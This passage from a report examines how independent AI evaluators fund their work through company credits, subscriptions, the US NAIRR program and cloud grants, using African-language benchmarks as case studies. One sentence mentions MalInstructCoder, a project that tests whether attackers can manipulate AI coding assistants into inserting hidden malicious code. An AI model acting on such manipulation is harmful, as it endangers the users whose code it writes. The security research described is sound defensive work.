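The free subscriptions are poorly suited to systematic testing. An evaluation has to give the same model the same tasks with the same settings, often thousands of times, and save every answer, which the API is built to do. In a chat app, a person types each question, and the app adds its own instructions and may search the web or draw on earlier conversations. The company can also change any of this from one day to the next. Someone who compares ChatGPT with Claude through their apps therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

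Usage limits add to the problem. *Risky-Bench* needs about 1,000 runs for each model, which would be impractical by hand even without a limit. OpenAI also warns that the models and features in a researcher's workspace can differ from those in ordinary ChatGPT, so the results might not describe the product the public uses.

Subscriptions are better suited to some narrower studies. A researcher who wants to know what advice ChatGPT gives to people with chest pain should probably test the app, because that is what those people use. Many subscriptions also include coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which can work through a set of programming tasks with little typing. The resulting score measures the model and the agent software together.

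The Claude plan also includes API credit. According to Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, a lab receives $20 a month for each standard seat and $100 for each premium seat, up to $500 a month. A lab could reach the limit with 25 free seats, or with five premium seats that cost it $75 a month. Over 12 months, it would receive $6,000 in API credits, six times the maximum grant from OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, without having to submit a research proposal for review. However, the lab needs enough real members to fill the seats, and it would have to spread a test that costs more than $500 over several months or pay the rest itself.

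OpenAI's terms are fairly clear about whether benchmarking is allowed, and Anthropic's are less clear. OpenAI requires participants to use ChatGPT for academic research, and its usage policy allows evaluation and benchmarking within limits, so a computer scientist who tests ChatGPT as a research project seems to be within the rules. The legal terms of the Claude plan, also called *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), don't mention benchmarking. They supplement Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service, which apply in full, so whether benchmarking is allowed depends on the Commercial Terms. Anthropic decides who is eligible at its sole discretion. If it ends the offer, labs that already have the discount keep it for the rest of their 12 months, as long as they stay eligible and active.

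The same terms allow Anthropic to end the discount if a lab doesn't use the plan for 90 days, and requests that the service declines to process don't count as use. In theory, a lab that sent only such requests could lose its discounted seats for inactivity. One ordinary question every 90 days would prevent this, so the rule on violation rates is a much bigger worry for red-teamers.

### Money for using models and money for testing them

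Developers announce much larger sums for science than they offer evaluators through open applications. OpenAI has committed more than $250 million through 2027 to outside scientific research, including ChatGPT for Academic Researchers. Individual awards are also larger. In the summer round, a researcher with four collaborators received five one-year subscriptions, worth about $12,000 at the list price of $200 a month each. An evaluator can request up to $1,000 in API credits through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program.

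Anthropic has supported hundreds of projects through AI for Science, and 100 grants at the current maximum of $50,000 would total $5 million. It has also committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a US government initiative to speed up science with AI. These figures are probably based largely on list prices. A free token or subscription costs the developer less than a customer would pay for it, so the figures overstate what the companies give up, as do those for evaluators' credits.

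Anthropic's spending on testing is much larger if it includes programs that researchers can't apply for. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page states that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this over five years. That is at least $200 million a year, four times the annual rate of the Genesis commitment. These figures don't support the conclusion that Anthropic spends more on promoting the use of its models than on having them tested. But the money goes to a partner Anthropic chose, and a university group with its own idea for a test can't draw on it.

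None of this shows why the companies divide their money as they do. There are far more scientists than people who test AI models, so even a funder that valued both equally would spend more on science in total. But that doesn't explain why each evaluation grant is so much smaller, since an evaluation that runs agents on long tasks can cost as much as a scientific project that uses them.

For now, some evaluators may do better applying to AI for Science, which is open to any researcher and includes computer science among its fields. A study of how often Claude misreads genetic data is useful to biologists and also evaluates Claude, so it could plausibly qualify for up to $50,000. A study of how easily Claude's safeguards fail is only an evaluation, and projects of this kind have the most trouble with Anthropic's usage policy.

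## The US National AI Research Resource

Researchers who work in the United States can also apply for computing time and credits through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). Volunteer reviewers judge the applications, so OpenAI and Anthropic don't pick the projects, unlike in their own credit programs. But NAIRR mostly provides time on computers that can't run those companies' closed models, and it relies on the companies to donate access to the models.

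### From a two-year pilot to a lasting program

In 2020, Congress ordered a task force to plan a shared national resource for AI research. According to Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, the task force's final report in January 2023 suggested starting with a pilot. In October 2023, President Biden told NSF to launch one within 90 days. NSF opened the pilot on January 24, 2024, with ten other agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies as partners. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* reported that NSF planned it as a two-year "proof of concept".

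The pilot was essentially a web portal where researchers applied for time on supercomputers that federal agencies already ran and for services that the partners donated. Antypas (2024), who runs NSF's computing office, noted in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* that Congress had not yet appropriated money for the full version.

The pilot's computing power was small by AI industry standards. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, estimates that it initially had the equivalent of roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By some assessments, Meta and Microsoft had each bought more than 150,000. About 87.5% of the pilot's capacity came from one supercomputer, Summit, which the Department of Energy expected to shut down that October. NSF later paid for extra GPUs on Delta and DeltaAI, two supercomputers in Illinois. According to ACCESS's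 *Investing in the Future of Research*, the two machines now provide NAIRR projects with the equivalent of 2.6 million GPU-hours a year on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. About 300 A100s running nonstop would supply the same amount.

The pilot was supposed to expire in January 2026, as Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* reported. NSF kept it running, and on September 1, 2026, it established an operations center to turn the pilot into a lasting program. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will receive $35 million over five years to lead the center, in collaboration with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center's tasks include running a new portal, coordinating the organizations that supply computers and models, and training and supporting users (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

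None of the $35 million buys computing for researchers. NSF's call for bids, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), bars the center from using the award to acquire or operate the machines that researchers' projects run on, or to hold competitions for new resources. The award comes to about $7 million a year, so it could not have bought much computing anyway. But the restriction matters for model testing because the center has no budget to replace OpenAI's donated credits if the company stops giving them. NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

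### What the donors promised

NSF publishes a list of the donations that partners committed to during the pilot. These are the ones most relevant to running AI models:

| Donor | Donation | Stated purpose or limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Applied research and courses at historically Black colleges and universities and minority-serving institutions |
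| Anthropic | API access to Claude | 10 researchers on climate-related projects |
| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure cloud credits, plus access to models that include OpenAI's | No required topic |
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, of which $24 million is cloud computing | No required topic |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits | At least 20 projects |
| Groq (a chip company) | Use of its service for running models | Up to 10 teams |
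| Voltage Park (a cloud company) | 1 million GPU-hours | No required topic |

OpenAI's $1 million is the only money on NSF's list that a donor reserved for safety and evaluation research. It makes up less than 2% of the roughly $57 million in donations with a stated dollar value, but it is large compared with the grants from OpenAI's Researcher Access Program.

Anthropic's original pledge supported tests of Claude only if they related to climate change. Anthropic may have dropped this condition since then. *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, a 2026 university guide from UCR Research Computing, lists Anthropic's API credits as a general benefit of the program and doesn't mention climate.

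Some of the smaller donations could help evaluators in other ways. IBM offered datasets and benchmarks for testing AI safety and trustworthiness, and the industry group MLCommons offered its platform for testing AI systems. Hugging Face promised 100 compute grants that could go toward evaluating models. Google's pledge included a partnership on red-teaming.

### What researchers received

Antypas (2025) reported in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* that researchers were using 80% of the partners' resources by April 2025. This probably means that four out of five donated resources had at least one user. It doesn't show that researchers had spent 80% of the money. Antypas counted 266 projects that used federal resources and 172 that used donated ones, and some used both. NSF doesn't appear to have published how much of OpenAI's $1 million researchers have spent, or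 on what.

In September 2025, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) listed the cloud services donated by Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause". They were still on pause in the updated list in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), from January 2026. Neither set of slides explains why. The donors may have delivered what they promised, since most of the pledges were for a fixed amount. By May 2026, Google was also missing from the partners named on the program's portal, NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities*, but that list may be incomplete, since it also leaves out Voltage Park.

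NSF warned applicants in its 2024 *NAIRR Pilot IIS Office Hours* that resources were first-come, first-served, with no guarantee that they would still be available later in the pilot.

Nvidia seems to have resumed its support in a different form. AInauten's *NAIRR Science Program Reshapes Scientific Research, Powered by NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*, a summary of a company post, describes cloud access to at least four of Nvidia's multi-GPU servers for at least a month, with technical help. Microsoft has also moved toward working with selected projects. In 2025, it offered up to $3.5 million in Azure credits through NAIRR's Deep Partnerships, in which a donor works closely with the researchers. According to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, Microsoft limited the offer to drug discovery, new materials and chip design. Evaluators could have applied for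 a share of Microsoft's original $20 million, which was open to nearly any well-reviewed AI project, but they had no obvious way to qualify for this offer.

### How to get an allocation

Applicants and everyone else who will use the allocation must belong to an eligible organization in the United States. Eligible organizations include universities, nonprofits, government bodies, and startups and small businesses that have federal grants. Only a few resources require US citizenship. As with OpenAI's program, the affiliation requirement excludes people who test models on their own. It also prevents an American team from sharing its allocation with a colleague in London.

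Applicants can choose among four types of project:

- Research projects, the main type, last up to 12 months. The application is a proposal of up to three pages.
- Start-up projects last up to three months and use a single resource. NAIRR caps their size and decides within about two weeks, based on a short form.
- Educational projects are for courses and training.
- Deep Partnerships have topics, deadlines and lengths that vary by donor.

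Evaluators can use a start-up project as a free pilot run, measure how many tokens or GPU-hours it takes, and base a full proposal on the result.

At least two reviewers read each research proposal. They judge whether it fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the team is ready to start and has relevant experience, and whether the method is feasible. They also consider whether the project needs NAIRR's resources and whether the applicant has justified the amount requested. Reputation counts for less than in Anthropic's early email applications. Michael and Middelkoop tell applicants to describe experience relevant to the work, without "a lengthy list of accolades".

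Many of the common mistakes that Michael and Middelkoop warn about concern arithmetic. They criticize one sample request for 18,000 node-hours on a Texas supercomputer with four GPUs per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. As justification, the applicant cited earlier experiments totaling at most 5,600 GPU-hours and never explained how one number led to the other. Michael and Middelkoop compare the reviewer's job to grading a math problem.

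A sample request rated as excellent asks for $16,000 in OpenAI credits. The applicant runs a website for a research community and wants to add features based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The applicant uses a test and the site's traffic to estimate a monthly need of 50 million input tokens at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $1,375 a month, although the request says $1,335. An evaluator could build a request the same way, using the formula for the cost of an evaluation.

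The $16,000 is 16 times the maximum grant from OpenAI's program, and OpenAI's $1 million would have paid for 62 projects of this size. NAIRR sets no upper limit on computing requests, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, though it may reduce an award to fit what is available.

Applicants wait about as long as they do for OpenAI's grants. NAIRR groups applications into monthly batches that close on the 15th and notifies successful applicants within three months. Setup takes another one to three weeks. In 2024, NAIRR usually promised a decision by the end of the month after the deadline, so the process has probably slowed. Researchers who use up their allocation can apply for a supplement, whereas OpenAI doesn't add to an existing grant.

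About 58% of requests had succeeded by April 2025, when Antypas reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. The true rate was probably a little higher, because some requests must still have been under review. But a successful applicant may receive much less computing time than the proposal asked for. OpenMined's *One Year In*, an account by one of the donors, reports that researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the first year. Dahan and colleagues list about 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation on federal machines. If all of them ran continuously for NAIRR alone, which they don't, they would supply 12 million GPU-hours a year. The 100 million hours measure what researchers asked for, so OpenMined seems to have it backward in suggesting that they show computing is available and access to data is the real bottleneck. Researchers may have padded their requests, but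 the gap between requests and supply is too large for padding to explain all of it.

Evaluators are in a better position than many other applicants, because running a model takes far less computing than training one. They may have more trouble paying their other expenses. NAIRR provides resources but no money for the research itself, and expects applicants to have other funding. A nonprofit that needs to pay human graders or a programmer has to get the money from a foundation or another agency. According to OpenMined, nonprofits made only 5% of requests in the first year, compared with 69% from the country's most research-intensive universities.

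NAIRR requires recipients to make their results openly available and to explain in their proposals how they will do so. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires recipients of its credits to publish. NAIRR recipients also submit short progress reports and a final report. NAIRR lists each award on its website with the lead researcher's name, the title, a summary and the resources allocated, so anyone could check which subjects it supports. OpenAI publishes no such list for its own program.

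### How many projects tested models

Bruch reports that NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects over roughly the same period. Neither gives the number that tested AI models, and NSF doesn't seem to have published that figure.

The projects that NSF chooses to publicize are a poor guide. Judging by their titles, none of the 12 projects featured on the portal in May 2026 was an evaluation of an existing model. They dealt with subjects such as water, farm robots and nuclear energy. But three of the five projects described in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* examined how AI systems behave or work inside:

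- At Cornell University, researchers used a start-up allocation for KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI systems tie and untie knots from images. The systems did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex.
- At the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, a team built MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output still looked normal. NSF reports that the team found a new security risk.
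- At Northeastern University, the National Deep Inference Fabric is using DeltaAI to let other researchers study the internal computations of large language models.

Researchers at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute used NAIRR to build Hubble, an open-source tool for studying how and why language models memorize their training data.

In one of the clearest examples of an evaluation, doctoral students at the University of Utah used DeltaAI to assess the accuracy, reliability, robustness and trustworthiness of compressed language models. Compression makes a model smaller, usually by storing each parameter with less precision or by removing parameters that have little effect, so it can run on cheaper hardware. Organizations with little money are the most likely to use compressed models and the least able to check what compression has broken. The students had good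 reason to measure several qualities separately, because a model can get worse in one respect while its overall score barely changes. Bates describes the project as a first step and gives no results.

This study suits a public supercomputer. Compressing a model requires access to its parameters, so the researchers had to use open-weight models. A fair comparison also requires running the full model and each compressed version on the same tasks, which multiplies the number of runs. On DeltaAI, those runs use GPU-hours but no API credits, and no developer has to approve them.

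### Testing a closed model still needs the developer

The same students could not have used DeltaAI to test Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't give NAIRR the models' parameters. The students would have needed credits or cash instead. NAIRR has distributed credits when a developer or cloud company donated them, but it doesn't give out cash.

In January 2026, the list of available model services included OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's cloud was paused, so applicants had no obvious way to get credits for testing Google's Gemini models. Comparing all three companies' models would therefore have required other funding for at least one of them.

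The choice of model also affects how much the developer learns about a project. After reviewers select a proposal, a matching committee with a representative from every resource provider decides which resources the project gets. Applicants who request only government resources can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the private partners. Applicants who want to test OpenAI's models with OpenAI's credits can't use this option, because the request has to go to OpenAI. The developer can therefore find out about a critical study before it begins.

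Dahan and colleagues don't say whether a donor's representative can refuse a project that the reviewers approved. Even without a formal veto, a donor can limit its gift to certain topics, as Anthropic did with climate, or let it run out. NAIRR also doesn't promise an exemption from the developers' usage policies, so a red-teamer who receives OpenAI credits through NAIRR presumably faces the same risk of a ban as one who receives them directly.

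Public machines remain well suited to tests of open-weight models, but the models' size is becoming a problem. At one byte each, the 3 trillion parameters of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fill 3,000 gigabytes, and a standard H100 holds 80 gigabytes. An evaluator would need 38 H100s just to load the model, nearly half of the 80 on Purdue University's Anvil supercomputer. Storing the parameters at half that precision would halve the number of GPUs, but the evaluator would be testing a compressed version of the model.

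### Money, law and priorities

Congress still has not passed a law specifically for NAIRR. In September 2025, FedScoop reported that Congress had not authorized a full-scale version, despite support from both parties. The CREATE AI Act would have authorized one, and NSF had expected the full program to cost billions of dollars. NSF cited no new law when it established the operations center a year later. The center therefore depends on NSF's ordinary budget, and NSF has made continued funding conditional on the center's performance, NAIRR's priorities and the money available.

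Most of the money for hardware comes from other programs. The largest is a computing facility in Texas with total funding of about $457 million. Its main supercomputer, Horizon, is meant to have 100 times the AI capability of NSF's largest system in 2024. The director of the Texas center says the facility will provide the computing that NAIRR users need for large projects. In August 2026, NSF announced a $100 million program of state and regional AI hubs to widen access to computing. NSF presents the hubs as support for scientific discovery and workforce training, aims much broader than testing models.

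NAIRR's stated priorities have shifted in the same direction. The first call for proposals emphasized safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The next call, in May 2024, covered many more subjects, including cancer, agriculture and manufacturing. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* shows that "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" was still a focus area. By September 2025, the focus areas no longer mentioned safety. The closest one now combines AI methods for scientific discovery with "interpretability, security and trust".

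One of NAIRR's four overall goals also changed. In April 2024, Antypas described it as advancing trustworthy AI. A year later, it was to "advance public trust in AI". These aims differ because a good evaluation may give the public reasons to trust a model less. NSF has since changed the goal again, to advancing AI interpretability, security and trust.

These changes may not have hurt evaluators much. Dahan and colleagues still list "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example use of NAIRR. A proposal to test whether an agent leaks private data could easily fit under security. But a proposal to study whether a model deceives its users would need more justification than it did in 2024.

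The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended the operations center. Ashley Atkins, the center's deputy director, told Bruch that it also aligns with the government's Genesis Mission because it gives researchers access to the computing and data they need. Neither Bruch nor NSF mentions any Genesis money for NAIRR, so for now the two seem to share mostly a purpose. The connection could still affect evaluators, because reviewers score each proposal on its fit with the focus areas, which NSF can change without a new law.

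NSF can also affect a project by ending the grant that pays its staff. Government Executive reports that the agency began terminating grants in large numbers in April 2025, after the Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some of the terminated grants dealt with deepfake detection, also a subject of early NAIRR projects, though there is no evidence that the same teams were involved. Because NAIRR expects researchers to bring their own funding, a team that lost its grant could still have GPU-hours but no staff to use them.

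### The UK and European programs

The UK's AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that researchers at 43 universities have run 414 projects on them. The machines had enough capacity for everyone during the period consultants evaluated for the government. Capacity is now getting tighter, partly because the government also allocates time through Sovereign AI, a state-backed venture fund for startups. Such a fund presumably looks for commercial promise, while NAIRR's reviewers look for a feasible research plan. The European Union's AI Factories, support centers built around public supercomputers, also give companies a larger role than NAIRR does. As of 2025, they granted small amounts of time to startups and small businesses in order of arrival, sent larger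 requests to expert reviewers, and had separate calls for scientists. Both programs mainly provide supercomputer time, so British and European evaluators who want to test a closed model have to get credits elsewhere.

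## Cloud credits in several pieces: three African language benchmarks

Evaluators who can't get enough support from one program sometimes combine several. The projects behind IrokoBench, AfroBench and Uhura, three benchmarks for African languages, did this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Members of Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers who work on African languages, led all three. Most existing benchmarks were in English, and those for African languages mostly covered simpler tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic.

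### IrokoBench and its five sources

*IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2024) tested ten open-weight and six closed models in 17 African languages. Professionals translated three sets of English questions: school math problems, multiple-choice questions on subjects such as geography and international law, and pairs of sentences where the model must decide whether the first implies or contradicts the second. GPT-4o did best, averaging 59% in the African languages and 87% in English. The best open-weight model, Google's Gemma 2 27B, averaged 37% in the African languages.

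The project needed cash as well as credits to pay translators. Translating 1,020 of the sentence pairs cost about $550 in South Africa and $356 in Nigeria, and the team had three sets to translate into more than a dozen languages. A grant from the Lacuna Fund, whose founders include the Rockefeller Foundation and Google's charity, presumably covered this. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program paid for the runs on OpenAI's models, and Google Cloud credits from an academic program linked to Gemma 2 paid for those on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Oracle gave computing credits, and the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, gave a grant. Adelani and colleagues don't say who funded their runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus.

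The team had to apply for each of the five separately, and each had its own time limit. This was a lot of administration for one benchmark, but it meant that no single company could have stopped the project. If OpenAI had withdrawn its credits, the team would have lost the GPT results but kept the translations and the other models' results.

Adelani and colleagues first posted the paper in June 2024, but the current version tests a GPT-4o release from that August, so they had enough support to run at least one more round of tests. The questions have stayed useful longer than the scores because other researchers can use them to test newer models.

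### AfroBench and its cheaper version

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) combines 22 datasets, including all three of IrokoBench's question sets, into a benchmark with 15 tasks and 64 African languages. The paper has been extended since 2023, and its main results now cover ten open-weight models and two closed ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Each closed model cost about $2,500 to test, and the team spent another $1,200 on Together AI, which hosts open-weight models. At OpenAI's current limit of $1,000, one grant would pay for less than half of the GPT-4o run. Ojo and colleagues write that the costs forced them to choose which models to include and biased the selection. The two closed models they chose came from OpenAI and Google, which had both given them credits. They may have picked the two most popular models for other reasons, but AfroBench's main results include no Anthropic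 model, although IrokoBench had tested one.

The team also saved money by using three wordings of each question, instead of its usual five, for tasks that require long answers. It used several wordings because a model's score can depend on the phrasing.

Ojo and colleagues created AfroBench-Lite, which has seven datasets and 14 African languages, to make it cheaper to add new models to their public leaderboard. Based on the sizes they list, the full benchmark has about 385,000 test items and Lite has about 60,000. If the cost per item stayed the same, a run that costs $2,500 on the full benchmark would cost about $400 on Lite.

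When newer models came out, the team tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and the Africa-focused Lugha-Llama on Lite only, so the other 50 languages have results only for older models. A colleague who isn't a co-author of the paper contributed the runs for two of the four models.

Models also score higher on the smaller set. GPT-4o averages 49.8% on the math problems across the 17 African languages in the full benchmark, but 57.3% across the 14 in Lite. Lite leaves out Ewe, Twi and Vai, and Adelani and colleagues had found that Ewe and Twi were among the languages in which models did worst. Comparisons are still fair if all the models are tested on the same version. But a reader who compares a new model's Lite score with an old model's full score could mistake the effect of easier languages for progress.

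### Uhura and OpenAI's larger role

Bayes, Azime and colleagues (2024) had two English benchmarks translated into six African languages for *Uhura*. One consists of school science questions. The other, TruthfulQA, checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions about subjects such as health and law.

Besides providing credits, OpenAI funded the development of Uhura's datasets, and three of the 14 authors worked there. Another employee advised on how to run the tests, and Bayes and colleagues write that discussions with OpenAI staff "helped shape our research direction". Adan and colleagues link Uhura to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, but that program gives only API credits, so the money for the datasets must have come from elsewhere in the company. Adan and colleagues also link Uhura to Anthropic's credit program, although Bayes and colleagues thank only OpenAI.

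OpenAI's models took the top two places. On the science questions, o1-preview averaged 92% in the African languages, GPT-4o 77% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%. OpenAI's involvement is a reason to read these results carefully, but questions with fixed answers leave less room for favoritism than essays would. Bayes and colleagues also published results that were bad for OpenAI. GPT-4 answered 25% of the science questions correctly in Hausa, about the same as guessing among four options. On TruthfulQA, o1-preview scored 82.5% in English and 69.3% in the African languages.

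If OpenAI influenced the project, it probably did so earlier, when the team decided what to test. The translators objected to some of the English questions, including one about flying the US flag at night and one that called Africa a country. A benchmark written from scratch could have asked about misconceptions common in Nigeria or Ethiopia. But the IrokoBench team, which had no authors from OpenAI, also translated English tests, so OpenAI's involvement isn't needed to explain the choice to translate.

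Even with OpenAI's support, running o1-preview cost too much for Bayes and colleagues to include it in their analysis of whether worked examples help a model. They tested fixed 2023 and 2024 versions of the models. AfroBench has since reused Uhura's science questions, but not its translation of TruthfulQA, and AfroBench-Lite includes neither. Someone would have to pay for new runs to find out whether newer models repeat fewer falsehoods in Hausa.

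### What the cloud companies offer now

A team that wanted to build a similar benchmark today could apply to several cloud companies. Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle offer:

| Company | Who can apply | Maximum | Length and renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Faculty, postdoctoral researchers and PhD students in approved countries | $5,000, or $1,000 a year for PhD students | 12 months; one award, except that PhD students can reapply each year |
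| AWS | Full-time faculty, research staff and graduate students at accredited institutions | $5,000 for students; no cap for faculty and staff | 12 months; new application |
| Oracle | Researchers whose projects Oracle accepts | $1,000 starter award; larger project awards vary | Tied to the project; new application |

The limit of one award matters more than the amount. A professor's $5,000 from Google would pay for two full AfroBench runs at Gemini 1.5 Pro prices, after which the professor would need another funder. Google's *Application guidelines* let faculty qualify for a second award by referring two other qualified applicants, which suggests Google sees the program partly as a way to find customers. In earlier guidance, Google described the credits as seed funding that was "not designed to fully fund research".

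Google takes six to eight weeks to review an application. Its *Terms of Service for Teaching, Learning, and Research credit programs* require recipients to activate the credits within 60 days of the start date they gave and to use them only for the project in their application. An earlier version of the program's FAQ also let Google revoke awards and change the eligibility criteria at any time.

AWS doesn't cap credits for faculty and staff, but it takes 90 to 120 days to review a proposal, long enough for a developer to replace the model the applicant wanted to test. The "benchmark tests" it supports are tests of whether moving research to the cloud works well, not tests of AI models. An evaluator would probably do better to propose a public tool that other researchers can reuse, which AWS also supports. AWS's *Proposal review process* (2024) excludes ongoing projects, and a leaderboard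 that tests every new model is one almost by definition.

Oracle offers its $1,000 award for small or short computing jobs. For larger awards, Oracle considers a project's potential impact and how much Oracle's cloud is likely to help. It promises to keep applications confidential.

Microsoft has closed the program that supported AfroBench. The program, *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*, gave researchers access to models on Azure, and one of its aims was to develop new ways of evaluating models. In 2023, recipients could get up to $20,000 in Azure credits, according to Boston University's *Call for Proposals*. Under the terms in Microsoft's *How to apply*, a full-time faculty member had to lead the project, and the research had to fit Microsoft's approved uses of OpenAI's models. Microsoft could publicize the proposal but did not have to give rejected applicants feedback. The program's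 successor funds research on AI agents through "Grand Challenges".

Microsoft also offers Azure Research Credits for trying out an idea, moving existing research to Azure or building research tools. The credits last as long as the agreement with the recipient, who then has to reapply. Adan and colleagues found no automatic renewal in any of the programs the African projects had used.

### Who designs the test and who controls the resources

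In their November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues ask whether such support leaves evaluators in charge of their work. Their framework, PAAI, considers power, access, adequacy and independence. Power consists of design authority, which means deciding what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which means controlling the computing, data, funding and access to models. Access covers the terms on which evaluators get these resources, and adequacy covers whether the test is rigorous and suits the place it is about.

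The study covers African projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Adan and colleagues found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each one separately and then settled their disagreements by discussion. They rated the independence of the African participants in eight projects:

| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
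|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint test (Kenya's part) | Others | Others | None |
| Joint test of agents (Kenya's part) | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| IrokoBench, AfroBench and Uhura | African team | Others | Partial |
| InkubaLM | African team | Partly the African team | Partial |
| Sunbird AI's speech recognition study | African team | African team | High |
| SAfriSenti | African team | African team | High |

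They didn't rate the other four. In two medical studies, one of herbal remedies and one of fetal ultrasound, no African author had a role in the design or analysis. The ultrasound team in Barcelona used a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware can't explain why the African hospitals only supplied images. The remaining two are a Kenyan critique of an OpenAI medical benchmark and a Rwandan-led review of AI in universities, and neither involved running any models.

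Adan and colleagues use the two kinds of authority to sort projects into types. They call a project "extractive collaboration" if outsiders control the resources and at least part of the design. "Dependent innovation" means that an African team designs the evaluation but relies on others to run it. In "constrained independence", the team also controls at least some of the resources but can't afford to expand or continue.

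The two highly rated projects were modest. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organization, used a Hewlett Foundation grant and about 20 GPU-hours to study how much audio a speech recognition model needs to learn Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. The SAfriSenti team collected more than 115,000 tweets in five southern African languages to test whether models could recognize the feelings expressed in them. The team used university computers, paid for its own cloud services, and had volunteers label the tweets.

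### How much the pattern proves

No project that controlled only the design had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues call this a documented pattern, not a statistical result, because there are so few cases. They also acknowledge that the link follows partly from their definitions, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

This understates the problem, because their coding rules define partial independence as control over design and publication combined with reliance on resources that someone else can withdraw. A team that designs its own evaluation and runs it on a company's credits fits this definition, so it could not have been rated high. It could have been rated lower if a company had interfered with its methods or its paper, but none of the three benchmark teams was. The more informative result may therefore be that teams with almost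 no control over their resources still controlled what they tested and published.

The ratings for resources are also inconsistent. Adan and colleagues say they treat provider credits as partly under the evaluator's control, and they do so for InkubaLM, a small language model that the South African company Lelapa AI built and tested with free Azure credits. But they rate the three benchmarks as having no such control, although those teams also used credits and IrokoBench had a foundation grant as well. They may have been distinguishing between running your own model on rented GPUs and sending questions to a company's closed model. If they had followed their stated rule, none of the projects that ran models would show what design authority achieves without control over resources.

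The type of model is probably the most important difference. Sunbird AI trained the models it tested and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing ones, so neither had to ask OpenAI or Google for access. A grant-funded study of GPT-4o would still have depended on OpenAI. Groups that test their own models also don't provide the outside check on a developer that independent evaluation is supposed to. The high ratings show that a small grant can support good research, but not that replacing credits with cash would have made Uhura or AfroBench equally independent.

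### Canada and Kenya in the joint tests

Adan and colleagues wanted to know whether the pattern was specific to Africa, so they also studied three joint tests by government AI institutes from ten members of an international network. The institutes published a pilot in November 2024, a test of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025 and a test of agents in July 2025. There are 29 records, one for each institute in each test, because the United States was absent from the last. Seven of them contain very little information because the pilot's report names only the three institutes that led it.

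Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three exercises. In the multilingual test, Singapore's institute wrote the scoring guide and ran the main tests on its own platform, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. Kenya's institute labeled and analyzed the Swahili answers. In the agent test, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore's ran them. Of the four non-leading institutes that contributed substantially to the design of that test, only Kenya's has no record of running a model.

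Kenya is the poorest member, but national income can't fully explain its role, because Canada had much the same role and could presumably have paid for the computing. Canada's institute translated prompts, labeled answers and wrote the analyses for Farsi and, in the earlier test, Cantonese. There is no record of it running a model in any exercise, and it contributed less to the design than Kenya did. The way the leaders divided the work must also matter, although Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have preferred to specialize in languages. The reports don't show whether either institute asked to run models.

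The division of work may have affected quality. In the agent test, the models grading the answers disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, depending on the grader. Disagreement was usually highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice errors in Swahili, but Singapore's institute controlled the scoring. Kenya would not necessarily have built a better grader.

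### What the credits made possible

The teams that used company credits were more independent than Kenya was in either joint test, according to Adan and colleagues' ratings. A team with credits and an API account can pick its models, write its own prompts and rerun a test if the result looks odd. Kenya's institute received answers from models that someone else had chosen and run.

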